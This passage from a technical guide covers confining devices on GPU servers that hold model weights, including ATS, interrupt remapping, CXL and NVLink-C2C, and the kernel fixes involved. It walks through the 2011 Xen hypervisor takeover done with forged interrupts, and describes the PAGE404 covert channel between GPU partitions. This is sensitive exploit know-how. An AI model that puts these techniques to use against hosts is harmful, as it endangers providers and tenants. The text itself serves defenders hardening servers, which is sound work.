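which is a tiny part of an 80 GB GPU. In the test in which throughput fell from 190 to about 150 Gb/s, the card used 16 connections in turn. At 32 MB per message, they touched 512 MB of memory, or 131,072 pages. Each miss made the card ask the IOMMU again, and the IOMMU's own cache then missed more often too. If the card can cache a 2 MiB page as one entry, the same 30,000 entries cover about 63 GB, so an operator should check the page size before blaming ATS for slow transfers.

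### Stellar's network card marks addresses itself

Stellar avoids these cache misses by not using the IOMMU to translate GPU memory addresses. Alibaba extended the card's table of registered memory, which is much larger than the translation cache, so that each entry also records the final physical address and whether the memory belongs to the host or a GPU.

When data arrive for a GPU in Alibaba's Stellar system, the network card looks up the address, marks the request as translated and sends it to the switch, which delivers it directly. The card marks requests for host memory as untranslated, so they go to the IOMMU as usual. Throughput stayed level as messages grew. Alibaba had run Stellar in production for more than a year when Lu and colleagues published their results in 2025.

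The GPU path depends entirely on the card and the host software that fills its table. With ordinary ATS, a card that follows the protocol gets each physical address from the IOMMU. In Stellar, a wrong table entry sends data to the wrong GPU memory, and the IOMMU cannot block the transfer.

All of a card's virtual devices also share one requester ID. This avoids the 32-entry limit, but the IOMMU can't use the ID to tell one customer's traffic from another's. Stellar instead separates customers by giving each virtual machine its own registers on the card and having the card reject access to memory registered under another customer's RDMA protection domain. The host driver controls allocation of the registers and protection domains. A flaw in the card's logic or in that driver could expose one customer's model weights to another.

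Alibaba can reasonably accept this because it designed the card and can inspect its logic. A provider that buys cards has to rely on the vendor's assurance. Marking only GPU requests has one advantage over ordinary ATS, because the host could refuse translated requests at the root complex and still leave the direct path through the switch open. A hijacked card could then reach GPUs below its own switch but not all of host memory.

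Stellar also stopped mapping all of a container's memory in advance. It maps memory in 2 MiB blocks when a program first uses it, which cut the start-up time for a 1.6 TB container from 305 seconds to 20 in one test. This exposes less memory to the card, but it caused a bug. One block covered both a GPU's command queue and a network card register next to it. After the network program ended, the block stayed mapped because the GPU was still using its queue. The container's operating system then put a new GPU queue at the register's old address, so the GPU's requests went to the network card and caused errors the system couldn't recover from. This happened without an attack, and the IOMMU allowed every address the devices used. Alibaba fixed the bug by moving the register to a separate address range.

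### Translations that survive a reset

A device with its own cache can also keep stale translations by accident. Hypervisors routinely reset devices, for instance before assigning them to another virtual machine, and PCIe lets a device ignore invalidation messages during a reset. The kernel's invalidation command then times out. In the Arm patches, Chen warns that after such a timeout the device may still hold translations for pages the kernel has reassigned.

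*Disable ATS via iommu during PCI resets* (Chen, 2025) proposed that Linux follow the PCIe specification's advice and turn ATS off before resetting a device. The kernel first puts the device in a domain that blocks all its DMA. The IOMMU driver then refuses new translation requests, stops sending invalidations and waits for the outstanding ones to finish. After the reset, the kernel restores the device's previous domain.

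Linus Torvalds merged this work into Linux 7.0 on 12 February 2026, according to the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/iommu/intel, branch v7.0-rc7* (2026). The same log lists a related fix from March. Before that fix, when an invalidation timed out on an Intel machine, the kernel could fail to resend it and wait forever, so one unresponsive card could lock up a processor core.

In May 2026, Roedel asked Torvalds to merge eight patches by Chen that fixed bugs in the reset code, including a possible kernel crash and mistakes in handling nested resets (*IOMMU Fixes for Linux v7.1-rc3*, 2026). Operators who rely on this protection should use a kernel that includes those fixes rather than the first release of 7.0.

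Two gaps remained after the original merge:

- **Failed resets.** The kernel restored the device's normal domain even if the reset had failed, so a faulty card could return to service with stale translations. Chen proposed a correction in March 2026.
- **Resets that the hardware starts.** A port can cut off a device after a serious error, and the kernel learns of it only afterwards. In the discussion of the 2025 patches, Gunthorpe argued that if an invalidation fails, the IOMMU must block the device's access to that memory, probably by disabling ATS and refusing translated requests.

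Chen's later Arm patches would do much of this. They identify the device that failed to answer, turn off its ATS permission and keep it quarantined until a successful reset. In May 2026 Chen withdrew the fourth version to prepare a smaller one, and the feature isn't in the summary of IOMMU changes for Linux 7.3 in August.

All these patches rely on the device behaving correctly after a reset. Hostile firmware could save physical addresses before the reset and use them as soon as the kernel turns ATS back on.

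Even devices that aren't malicious can mishandle invalidation. Linux disables ATS on early versions of Intel's IPU E2000, a kind of DPU, because they misread the byte order in invalidation messages and could keep using old translations. Matlack (2026), in *Ensure ATS disabled via quirk before notifying IOMMU drivers*, found that the kernel disabled ATS too late for hot-plugged devices and virtual functions, which could make the Intel driver use memory it had already freed.

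### Which devices should get it

| Device | Grant ATS? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network card using GPUDirect in a virtual machine | Yes, if the operator controls and verifies its firmware | The gain is large |
| Network card using GPUDirect on bare metal | Usually not | Letting it reach the GPU through the switch can be as fast, and the IOMMU still protects host memory |
| DPU | No, unless it carries GPUDirect traffic | It is the device most exposed to attack |
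| NVMe drive | No | Weight loading uses large transfers and has little to gain |
| GPU on ordinary PCIe | Only if a test shows a clear benefit | User programs run on it |
| Management controller | No | It is too slow to benefit |

GPUs on cache-coherent links are an exception because they depend on ATS.

On bare metal, whether to enable ATS depends on which memory matters most, because ATS can expose the GPU and all of host memory, including the page cache. ATS may still be necessary if the driver gives the card IOVAs for GPU memory.

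If no device needs ATS, the boot option `pci=noats` turns it off for the whole server and makes Linux try to enable translation blocking on the ports that support it. If only some devices need ATS, the operator should disable it in the other cards' settings and use `config_acs` to turn on translation blocking at the ports above them. Disabling ATS on a card lets it work normally behind a blocking port, and the port still blocks translated requests if someone hijacks the card.

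An operator can check a device by looking for `ATSCtl: Enable+` or `Enable-` in the output of `lspci -vvv`. The device supplies that value, so a hostile card could falsify it. `TransBlk+` on the port above the device is better evidence. On a B300-generation server, the nearest port may be inside the ConnectX-8 card, so the operator should also check the root port in the processor. Blocking at the root port protects host memory, but it can't stop the card's internal switch from passing a marked request to the GPU.

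An invalidation timeout in the kernel log means a device's cache may no longer match the IOMMU's tables. On Arm servers the message includes "ATC invalidate timeout". If the timeout appears during a reset on an older kernel, the most likely cause is the missing reset patches. If it appears at any other time, the operator should stop the workload and take the card out of service until a full reset succeeds and someone has checked its firmware.

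## Stopping devices from forging interrupts

A PCIe device raises an interrupt by sending a memory write to a special address. The IOMMU's page tables don't cover that address, so a device that can reach only its own buffers may still be able to forge interrupts. A forged interrupt can crash a server, and in 2011 two researchers used one to take over a hypervisor. The defence is interrupt remapping, a separate function of the IOMMU with its own table and settings.

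### How a memory write becomes an interrupt

An interrupt makes a processor core pause its work and run a piece of kernel code called a handler. Older devices signalled interrupts over dedicated wires. Current devices use message-signalled interrupts (MSIs), which Wojtczuk and Rutkowska (2011), in *Following the White Rabbit*, describe as ordinary PCIe writes of exactly four bytes. On Intel and AMD processors, the address lies between 0xfee00000 and 0xfeefffff. In the original format, three fields matter most:

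| Field | Where it is | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Address | The processor core to interrupt |
| Vector | Data | The handler that the core runs |
| Delivery mode | Data | How the core treats the message, for example as an ordinary interrupt |

For example, writing 0x41 to 0xfee0c000 makes core 12 run the handler for vector 65. The kernel normally chooses the address and data when it sets up a device, and the device sends that write to raise an interrupt. But an MSI is the same kind of packet as any other DMA write, so anyone who controls where a device writes can choose a different address and data.

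This is easy to overlook. In vfio-users' *Avoiding VFIO NOIOMMU taint in safe situations*, a mailing-list discussion, a developer argued that VFIO's no-IOMMU mode was safe for a virtual device that couldn't perform DMA. The reply was that "The MSI-X interrupt is a DMA." (MSI-X is a newer form of MSI that gives a device more interrupts.)

The kernel can't use page tables to stop forged interrupts or to allow legitimate ones. According to OSDev Wiki's *Intel VT-d*, writes to the interrupt range don't go through the DMA translation tables. *intel-iommu* (Wang, 2022) quotes Intel as saying that software must not map any other address to this range, and that the IOMMU blocks requests whose translation leads there.

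The IOMMU also can't block the whole range, because that would stop legitimate interrupts too, as Rutkowska pointed out in the comments on *Following the White Rabbit* (2011), The Invisible Things blog post that announced the research. Rutkowska thought PCIe should have used a separate packet type for interrupts, but it was too late to change.

### The 2011 attacks on Intel VT-d

Wojtczuk and Rutkowska attacked the Xen 4.0.1 hypervisor from a virtual machine with its own network card. VT-d confined the card's memory access, but the host had no interrupt remapping. The attacker controlled the software in the virtual machine but did not modify the card's hardware or firmware.

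Xen didn't let the virtual machine change the card's MSI settings, but the card, like many devices, could split one incoming packet between several buffers. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska gave one buffer an address in the interrupt range and arranged for exactly four bytes of a packet to land there, which made the card deliver an interrupt of their choice.

They described three ways to use this:

| Forged interrupt | Effect | Main obstacle on Xen |
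|---|---|---|
| Start-up signal | A core restarts and runs code from the first megabyte of memory | Xen gave virtual machines no memory there |
| Hypercall, a request to the hypervisor | Xen treats the interrupt as a request from whichever virtual machine is running on that core | The attacker doesn't control the request's contents, and a failed attempt blocks further ones on that core |
| Processor exception | The handler misreads saved data because it expects an extra value | Xen detects an error and halts |

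Intel's manual doesn't list the start-up signal as something a message-signaled interrupt (MSI) can send, but the processor accepted it. If a hypervisor is running, Intel processors delay the signal until the hypervisor shuts down. In one test, the injected code played a tune just before the machine rebooted.

Wojtczuk and Rutkowska turned the forged hypercall into a working takeover:

1. The virtual machine made a genuine hypercall, and Xen began copying its arguments.
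2. The forged interrupt arrived during the copy, so Xen paused it to process a second, false hypercall.
3. The false call failed and left an error code in a register. When the first copy resumed, Xen used that register to work out how much data remained.
4. Read as a length, the error code was enormous. Xen copied far past the end of its buffer and overwrote its table of interrupt handlers, which let the attacker run code with the hypervisor's privileges.

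This exploit depended on how Xen was compiled. It worked with the default compiler settings on Fedora 13 but not on Fedora 14. The bug is therefore of historical interest, but a device can still choose its own interrupt vectors on any machine without interrupt remapping.

Xen's developers blocked the forged exception and added checks that reject hypercall interrupts from devices, but a virtual machine could still crash the server. Secualive's *CVE 2011 1898* links the research to a Xen security advisory and to updates for Fedora and openSUSE. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska had expected Intel to warn customers and revise its manuals, but reported that Intel apparently did neither. In KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, Williamson made interrupt remapping a default requirement for assigning a device to a virtual machine.

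### How interrupt remapping works

With interrupt remapping on, an MSI contains an index into a table instead of a vector and a destination. The kernel fills in the table, so the device can't choose the vector or the destination.

Suppose Linux gives entry 300 to the DPU at 53:00.0. In Intel's format, the index starts at bit 5 of the address, and Linux also sets bits 3 and 4. Bit 4 marks the new format, and bit 3 tells the IOMMU to add the number in the data field, here zero, to the index. The DPU's interrupt address is therefore

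0xfee00000 + 300 × 32 + 24 = 0xfee02598.

When the DPU writes to that address, the IOMMU does the following:

1. It checks the format. Linux sets the IOMMU to block old-format interrupts, which would let the device name a vector directly.
2. It reads entry 300 and blocks the interrupt if the entry is empty.
3. It compares the requester ID in the packet, 0x5300 for this DPU, with the ID in the entry.
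4. If they match, it sends the entry's vector to the entry's core, perhaps vector 65 on core 12.

If the network card at 9a:00.0 sends the same index, the IOMMU blocks the interrupt because the card's requester ID, 0x9a00, doesn't match the one allowed for that index. Han, who added this check to Linux, warned that without it a virtual machine with an assigned device could bring down another virtual machine or the hypervisor.

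The Linux kernel's driver for Intel interrupt remapping checks only the bus number for devices behind some older bridges and for devices that use several requester IDs on one bus, so another device on that bus could trigger their interrupts.

A forged requester ID is less useful for forging interrupts than for attacking memory. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska noted that no interrupt-remapping entry should contain a dangerous vector, so a device impersonating another can trigger only the other device's ordinary interrupts.

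Interrupt remapping also relies on address translation, because the remapping table is in host memory and a card in passthrough mode could rewrite it. Linux can turn remapping on while DMA translation is off, so a log line about remapping doesn't show that the IOMMU protects memory.

### Differences between Intel, AMD and Arm

Intel's Linux driver keeps one interrupt remapping table for each IOMMU unit, shared by all the devices below it, so the requester check is needed to stop one device from using another's entries. AMD's IOMMU normally uses a separate table for each device and selects it by requester ID, so an attacker gains nothing from another device's index.

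On Arm, the interrupt controller, rather than the SMMU, is responsible for stopping devices from forging interrupts. Auger therefore changed Linux to check the controller, and classed one older type, GICv2m, as unsafe. The newer GICv3 can isolate interrupts with a component called the ITS. Murphy fixed a case in which VFIO had wrongly treated servers with an ITS as unsafe because their MSIs bypassed the SMMU. Operators of Arm servers should therefore look for the ITS rather than a remapping message from the SMMU.

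### Settings that weaken the protection

On gpu-07, the boot log should include "DMAR-IR: Enabled IRQ remapping in x2apic mode". The equivalent on an AMD server is "AMD-Vi: Interrupt remapping enabled". According to the Linux kernel's list of boot options, remapping is on by default, but several settings and faults can weaken it:

| Setting or fault | Result | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| `intremap=off` | No remapping | The option on the kernel command line, and no "Enabled" message |
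| `intremap=nosid` | No requester checks | The option on the command line; the "Enabled" message still appears |
| Firmware opts out of x2APIC | Remapping stays on in an older mode | "x2apic is disabled because BIOS sets x2apic opt out bit" |
| Firmware's table omits an interrupt controller | No remapping | On Intel, "has no mapping iommu, interrupt remapping will be disabled" |
| Chipset with a known remapping fault | No remapping | A message that the chipset "contains an erratum" |
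| `allow_unsafe_interrupts=1` | User-space drivers and virtual machines can get devices without interrupt isolation | The option's value under `/sys/module` |

With `nosid`, a hostile device can trigger any interrupt in Intel's shared table, but it can't use a vector that isn't in the table. That makes `nosid` less dangerous than `off`, though harder to notice. The option exists for debugging and for platforms whose requester checks don't work, so a GPU server shouldn't need it.

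Firmware can ask the operating system not to use x2APIC, a newer mode of the processor's interrupt controllers that always blocks old-format interrupts. This opt-out is less serious than it sounds, because Linux also clears a separate setting, which should block those interrupts in the older mode. If that fails, Linux logs a warning that contains "you are vulnerable to IRQ injection". The operator can override the firmware's request with `intremap=no_x2apic_optout`.

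An incomplete firmware table is more serious, because it can turn remapping off on a machine that supports it. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska removed an interrupt controller from the table before boot, and Xen started without remapping even though its boot options required the IOMMU. They expected measured boot to miss the change, because the loader didn't appear to hash that table, but Intel's test software prevented them from confirming this. Linux also turns remapping off if a controller is missing, and then continues to boot. On a server with no virtual machines, the log may be the only sign that remapping is off.

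Faulty AMD firmware can have the same effect. A user's log in *AMD-Vi*, an old Fedora mailing-list post, contains "Disabling interrupt remapping due to BIOS Bug(s)", followed by messages showing that the IOMMU itself had started normally.

Linux doesn't print a warning for every failure, so operators should check for the "Enabled" message rather than the absence of an error.

VFIO provides a second check when a host assigns devices. If the platform can't isolate interrupts, VFIO blocks the assignment and logs "No interrupt remapping support", as in vfio-users' *Cannot get vfio-pci to work* (2018). The message names `allow_unsafe_interrupts` as a way to continue, so operators may be tempted to set the option and forget about it. The Linux kernel code for the newer iommufd interface also rejects unisolated devices unless an option with the same name is set, so operators should check both.

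### AMD fixes from 2026

Vasant Hegde of AMD fixed a bug in how Linux initialises AMD's IOMMU, according to the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/iommu, branch v6.18.40* (2026), a log of stable kernel changes. If the hardware lacked a feature for delivering interrupts to virtual machines, Linux correctly fell back to an older remapping mode, but then skipped other, unrelated initialisation steps. The patch doesn't describe this as a security flaw, and the fallback mode still remaps interrupts. Operators should install the fix, but its absence doesn't mean that devices can forge interrupts.

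The July log also includes a mitigation for CVE-2023-20585 on AMD's Milan and Genoa server processors when SEV-SNP is on. Linux now increases the IOMMU's event log, which records blocked requests, from 8 KB to its maximum of 512 KB. This matters to providers that offer encrypted virtual machines on these processors.

### What a device can still do

Remapping controls which interrupts a device can raise, but not how often. A hostile card can continuously send an interrupt it is allowed to send, keeping a core busy running the driver's handler. It can also send one at an unexpected moment, such as before a transfer has finished, which may expose a bug in the driver. If the card's interrupt count in `/proc/interrupts` rises much faster than its traffic, the card should be examined.

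An interrupt request can halt the host even when the hardware blocks it. Pék, Lanzi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Feasibility of Software Attacks on Commodity Virtual Machine Monitors*, tested Xen and KVM with interrupt remapping and x2APIC enabled. From a virtual machine, they made a network card send malformed interrupt requests. The chipset blocked the requests but reported each one as a hardware error, which reached the host as a non-maskable interrupt (one the processor can't ignore). Depending on its settings, the host either logged a false hardware fault or halted.

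Pék and colleagues thought that running code on the host this way would be difficult. They tested a desktop machine but warned that servers were especially exposed because they normally have this kind of error reporting turned on. The available fixes suppressed some error reports, including genuine ones, and needed new patches for each chipset. A provider should ask its server vendor how the current platform handles CVE-2013-3495, and test one server before renting out others of the same model.

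On Intel machines, Linux logs blocked interrupts with the prefix `INTR-REMAP`, the device's address and a reason. The most suspicious reasons are a failed source-ID check and a blocked compatibility-format interrupt, Intel's term for the old format. But the cause can be innocent. In Infradead's *ath11k and vfio-pci support*, a developer traced such a fault to a Wi-Fi card assigned to a virtual machine. The driver had given the card the virtual machine's interrupt address, 0xfee00000, instead of the host's, 0xfee00578.

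### How much this matters for model weights

On a single-tenant server without virtual machines, forged interrupts are a secondary risk. An attacker who controls the host's drivers already controls the host, so the remaining threat is a card with hostile firmware. That card can't read weights with an interrupt alone, and the shared pages and driver flaws described earlier are probably easier to exploit. A forged interrupt that crashes the server could still help the attacker, because the restart gives the card another chance to attack memory during boot. The operator should leave interrupt remapping on and treat an unexplained crash accompanied by `INTR-REMAP` faults as a possible attack.

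Interrupt remapping is essential on a shared server because a customer with root in a virtual machine and an assigned GPU or network card may be able to forge interrupts without modifying the device's firmware. If that gives the customer control of the hypervisor, ordinary virtual machines no longer protect anyone's weights. The provider should keep a server out of service if remapping or requester checks are off, and should never set `allow_unsafe_interrupts` to get device assignment working.

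## Confining GPUs on cache-coherent links (CXL and NVLink-C2C)

The GPU in gpu-07 exchanges buffers with the host over PCIe, and the IOMMU can block its requests for any other host memory. Some newer systems connect the GPU and the processor with a cache-coherent link instead. The GPU can then use ordinary program memory directly and keep parts of it in its own cache, while the hardware prevents either side from working with an outdated copy. To do this, the GPU needs physical addresses, which it gets through ATS. Disabling ATS for such a GPU also disables the link's main feature, so the host has to trust the GPU more than an ordinary PCIe card.

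The main links of this kind are Compute Express Link (CXL), an open standard, and NVLink-C2C, which joins NVIDIA's own processors and GPUs.

### What the IOMMU checks on CXL

CXL runs three protocols, CXL.io, CXL.cache and CXL.mem, over the same physical connection as PCIe. An accelerator such as a GPU may support all three, while a card that only adds memory needs just CXL.io and CXL.mem.

| Protocol | Purpose | Who starts a request | What checks permission |
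|---|---|---|---|
| CXL.io | Set-up, interrupts and ordinary DMA, much as on PCIe | Either side | For the device's DMA, the IOMMU |
| CXL.cache | Lets the device cache host memory | The device | The IOMMU, but only when it supplies the address |
| CXL.mem | Lets the processor use memory on the device | The processor | The processor's own page tables |

Suppose a CXL accelerator wants to read the buffer that the kernel has mapped at IOVA 0xffe45000:

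1. The accelerator sends an ATS translation request over CXL.io.
2. The IOMMU checks the page tables and replies with physical address 0x5c3a2000.
3. The accelerator requests the 64 bytes at that physical address over CXL.cache.
4. The processor's coherence hardware finds the latest copy, in memory or in a core's cache, and sends it. The IOMMU doesn't look up the address again.
5. The accelerator can keep the data in its cache until the processor asks for it back.

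Chen (2026) explains in *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices* that CXL.cache devices can't reach physical memory without ATS. Chen's patch quotes the CXL 4.0 specification as requiring devices to get the host physical address through an ATS request on CXL.io. The specification therefore relies on the device to send only addresses it received this way, respect read-only permission, and stop using an address when the host withdraws it. A hostile device could ignore the first two requirements and request any address.

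The host can add a coarse check by setting a trust level for each device. The CXL specification defines three levels, which allow CXL.cache requests for all memory, allow them only for memory on the device, or reject them all. The middle level protects host memory from these requests, and the device can still use ordinary DMA through the IOMMU. But if the host allows requests for its own memory, the trust level doesn't limit them to the pages that the kernel mapped. A buyer should ask which level the server's firmware sets, and whether the processor rejects addresses that it never gave the device.

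Markettos and colleagues used a PCIe card to demonstrate forged addresses. The CXL.cache risk described here is inferred from the specification, and a particular processor may have extra checks.

CXL.mem lets the processor store data in memory on a device's own board. The device controls those memory chips, so hostile firmware could read or change the data without sending a request to the host, and the IOMMU can't prevent this. An operator who puts model weights in CXL memory must trust that device's firmware with them.

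### ATS that stays on

Linux used to turn on ATS only when a device needed translation, so ATS might stay off for a device in passthrough mode. Chen's patches keep ATS on for CXL.cache devices and for some older NVIDIA GPUs that need it even when the IOMMU is bypassed. The patches are in Linux 7.2, according to NVIDIA's list of kernel patches.

In January 2026, Tian relayed a colleague's concern that Linux would enable ATS "blindly" for CXL.cache devices instead of giving a switch to administrators, some of whom might value security over functionality. Gunthorpe later said that ATS must be off while a device is in a domain meant to block its DMA. Intel's IOMMU driver was enabling ATS as soon as the kernel found a device, and Gunthorpe thought it should wait until the kernel attaches a domain, as the Arm driver does.

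The option `pci=noats` disables ATS across the whole server, so it is unsuitable where a coherent GPU needs ATS. An operator who doesn't need CXL.cache should look for a firmware setting that disables it, leaving the device with CXL.io.

### How a Grace GPU reads the processor's memory

NVIDIA's GH200, also called Grace Hopper, combines a 72-core Arm processor named Grace with a Hopper GPU. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, describe how NVLink-C2C combines ATS with cache coherence. A program can load weights into ordinary memory and pass the GPU the same pointer that it uses itself. This is shared virtual addressing (SVA), and it works roughly as follows:

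1. The GPU looks up the pointer in its own page tables and translation caches.
2. If it finds nothing, it sends a translation request over NVLink-C2C. The request includes a process address space ID (PASID), a number that identifies the program.
3. Grace's IOMMU, the SMMU, uses the PASID to find the program's page tables, which are the same ones the processor uses. It checks permission and returns a physical address.
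4. The GPU caches the answer and reads the memory directly over the link.

The SMMU enforces permissions when it answers the GPU's translation request, and the GPU's own memory management unit enforces them afterwards. A normal GPU program can't choose a physical address, so an attacker would first have to subvert the GPU's firmware, page tables or driver.

Even without an attack, SVA gives the GPU much wider access than separate buffers do. The GPU can reach all the memory that the serving process can, including any passwords or keys stored there, and a faulty GPU program could overwrite them. Operators should keep such secrets in a separate process that doesn't use the GPU.

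Judging from the design, a hijacked GPU might be able to read the rest of host memory by sending physical addresses of its own choosing. NVLink-C2C carries 900 GB/s in total, or 450 GB/s in each direction, so copying 140 GB could take about a third of a second. NVIDIA's platform guide doesn't state whether Grace checks a translated address a second time, which is the most important question for a buyer to ask.

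### GPU memory as ordinary system memory

On Grace Hopper, the NVIDIA driver normally adds the GPU's memory to Linux as a NUMA node with no processor cores. Linux can place ordinary program data there, and a program can move pages between CPU and GPU memory without changing its pointers.

When Linux exposes the GPU's memory as a NUMA node, the usual separation between host memory and GPU memory is weaker. If Linux places a program's pages on that node, the GPU can reach them without sending a request to the SMMU. An operator can run `numactl -H` to see whether the GPU's memory is listed as a node. Newer NVIDIA drivers offer Coherent Driver-based Memory Management, a mode that leaves the GPU's memory under the driver's control. This mode is the better choice where programs don't rely on Linux to manage that memory.

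Assigning a GPU in a Grace system to a virtual machine requires the nvgrace-gpu VFIO driver. NVIDIA lists support for Grace Hopper from Linux 6.9, for the Grace Blackwell GB200 from 6.14 and for the GB300 from 6.18. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, needs both ATS and PASIDs on Grace, so the virtual machine also needs a virtual SMMU.

As with any virtual IOMMU, the hypervisor keeps its own tables, which protect other customers as long as the GPU uses only the addresses it receives. If a hijacked GPU could forge addresses, it might also reach memory outside its virtual machine. A provider should therefore verify the GPU's firmware before giving the GPU to the next customer, as it would for a network card with ATS.

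### The settings NVIDIA requires

NVIDIA's platform guide applies to every system with a Grace processor or its successor, Vera, so it also covers Grace Blackwell. The settings most relevant to confinement are:

| Kernel setting | NVIDIA's advice for Grace | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_PASSTHROUGH=n` | Required | Makes translation the default |
| `CONFIG_ARM_SMMU_V3_SVA=y` | Required | Lets the SMMU use a program's page tables |
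| `CONFIG_IOMMU_SVA=y` | Required | Lets NVIDIA's memory driver detect and enable ATS |
| `CONFIG_ARM64_64K_PAGES=y` | Required with the GPU driver | Uses 64 KB pages |
| `CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_DMA_LAZY=y` | Recommended | Selects lazy mode |
| `CONFIG_INIT_ON_ALLOC_DEFAULT_ON=n` | Recommended | Stops the kernel from clearing memory whenever it allocates it |

Defenders and NVIDIA both want the first setting, `iommu.passthrough=0`, which gpu-07 uses. NVIDIA's *Appendix D* recommends it because the passthrough default in SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 disables ATS on Arm and prevents CUDA programs from running.

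On such a system, a working CUDA program was therefore a rough sign that the GPU wasn't in passthrough mode. Chen's patches make this sign less reliable because they let a GPU that needs ATS use it in passthrough mode too. Operators should check each IOMMU group's `type` file instead.

The other settings favour speed. With 64 KB pages, the sub-page exposure around a 1,500-byte packet can grow from 2,596 bytes to 64,036. A full lazy-mode queue of single pages covers

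256 × 65,536 bytes = 16,777,216 bytes, or 16 MiB,

instead of 1 MiB. Without clearing, a newly allocated page may also hold whatever its last owner left there. Lazy mode and uncleared memory are only recommendations, so an operator who distrusts the network cards can use `iommu.strict=1` and `init_on_alloc=1` instead, and measure the cost. The 64 KB pages have to stay.

NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* states that Grace doesn't support ATS over PCIe, which should prevent a hijacked network card from using ATS to bypass the SMMU and read host memory. This doesn't conflict with the CUDA requirement, because the GPU sends its translation requests over NVLink-C2C. In the Blackwell systems the document describes, however, a hijacked ConnectX-8 card can still reach GPU memory directly through a feature called Data Direct Interface.

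For Vera, NVIDIA recommends Linux 6.18 or later and says that the Grace settings also apply unless it notes otherwise. It lists as required Chen's patches for permanent ATS and the changes that turn ATS off while Linux resets a device. Operators should therefore plan on Linux 7.2 or a vendor kernel that includes these patches. The required patches also cover realms, Arm's protected virtual machines, which must use bounce buffers for DMA. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its list whether a coherent GPU can access a realm's private memory, so a provider that plans to sell realms with coherent GPUs should ask NVIDIA.

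### Stale kernel page tables

Sharing page tables with a device caused a serious flaw in Linux on Intel and AMD processors. On these processors, every program's page tables also contain the kernel's mappings, in the upper part of the address range, so when a device uses SVA, the IOMMU can walk through kernel page tables too. It denies access at the final entry, but by then it has cached the entries above it.

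Linux told the IOMMU when a program's mappings changed, but not when the kernel freed one of its own page tables. NVD's *CVE-2025-71089* describes the possible attack:

1. The IOMMU caches an entry that points to a kernel page table.
2. The kernel frees the memory that held the table and reuses it, perhaps for data that an attacker controls.
3. The device requests an address in the same range. The IOMMU follows the cached entry and treats the attacker's data as a page table.
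4. The false table can lead the device to any physical address.

The IOMMU could also damage the reused memory on its own, because it writes to page tables to record which pages a device has used. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-71202*, an unprivileged local user can trigger the flaw. These accounts describe what an attacker could do, not a working exploit.

An x86 server is affected only if a device uses SVA. In the discussion of Lu's (2025) patches, *Fix stale IOTLB entries for kernel address space*, one developer knew of only one x86 driver that used SVA, Intel's IDXD. This driver controls the data-copying and compression accelerators built into many recent Xeon processors, so a GPU server could be exposed even if its GPUs don't use SVA. Grace isn't affected in the same way, because Arm processors keep the kernel's page tables separate from each program's.

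The developers fixed the flaw in two stages. According to NVD, they first turned SVA off on x86 in Linux 5.15.200, 6.1.163, 6.6.120, 6.12.64 and 6.18.4. The final patch, *iommu/sva* (Lu, 2025), turns it back on and makes the kernel queue freed page tables and purge the IOMMU's cached entries before reusing the memory. MITRE's *CVE-2025-71202* lists 6.18.7 and 6.19 as the first versions with this fix. NVD lists 5.2 as the oldest affected kernel and MITRE lists 4.4, so it is safest to treat any kernel that uses SVA without the fix as vulnerable.

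One rare case remains, when an administrator removes memory that the firmware reserved at boot. Lu notes that unprivileged users can't trigger it. Operators running a distribution's kernel should check the distribution's security notices, because distributions often add fixes without changing the main version number.

### Timing leaks between GPU partitions

PAGE404 is a demonstrated attack on a coherent system, but it leaks timing information rather than the contents of memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attacked GH200 machines whose GPUs were split into isolated partitions with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature. The spy and the victim each had their own partition and container but shared the host's GPU driver.

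The attack uses automatic page migration. The GPU counts how often its programs read each region of CPU memory. After 256 accesses to a region, the driver moves a 64 KB page into GPU memory to make later accesses faster. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and that all partitions share them.

A spy can bring one of its own pages close to the limit, wait, and then make the last few accesses. If the page doesn't move, another partition has probably pushed out the page's counter. The spy can also time the move, because the driver responds more slowly when other programs keep it busy. Two cooperating programs can use either method to pass hidden messages, and a spy can use either to learn something about a program that isn't cooperating.

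| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden message through one set of counters | 8,500 bits per second, 1.5% errors |
| The same through two sets | 15,500 bits per second, about 5% errors |
| Hidden message through migration delays | 8,100 bits per second, 4% errors, in about half of all runs |
| Identifying which of 20 language models was running | Up to 94% correct |
| The same, after training on another provider's machine | 72% correct |
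| Identifying which of 25 processor benchmarks was running | Up to 89% correct |
| Estimating the number of tokens in a request and its answer | Wrong by 4.6 tokens on average |

The token estimate comes from 20 prompts to one small model, Gemma 3 1B, that handled one request at a time. The estimate would be harder to make on a busy server that processes many requests together.

These channels are far too slow for stealing a large model. Sending 140 GB at 15,500 bits per second would take about 2.3 years, and the sender would already need access to the weights. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at the same rate would take less than a tenth of a second.

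NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. They replied that the attack doesn't require the spy and victim to share an NVLink connection. The researchers have the better argument about MIG, since the spy crossed a boundary that NVIDIA describes as hardware-enforced. But NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, and it threatens model weights much less than a GPU that can forge physical addresses.

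Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest giving each partition its own counters, which would need new hardware, and separating the partitions' use of the driver. They say that NVIDIA's vGPU software, which gives each customer a separate guest driver, doesn't support Arm. But NVIDIA's platform guide lists kernel patches for vGPU on Grace, so a provider should check whether its driver release supports it. Even with vGPU, delays in the shared host software might leak information.

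A provider can avoid the problem by giving each GH200 to a single customer. If customers must share one, the provider can set `uvm_perf_access_counter_migration_enable` to 0 in the open-source NVIDIA driver, which should turn off migration based on these counters. The provider should test the effect on speed first, because programs that keep data in CPU memory will then read it over the link every time.

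## Measuring the performance cost and deciding what to pay

Operators who switch off the IOMMU usually do so because they expect it to slow the server down or because they are following a vendor's guide. In 2015 the IOMMU could cut the throughput of the most demanding workloads by up to a factor of ten. In its tuning guide for 800-series network cards, Intel (2026) still suggests setting `intel_iommu=off` if the IOMMU causes significant performance problems.

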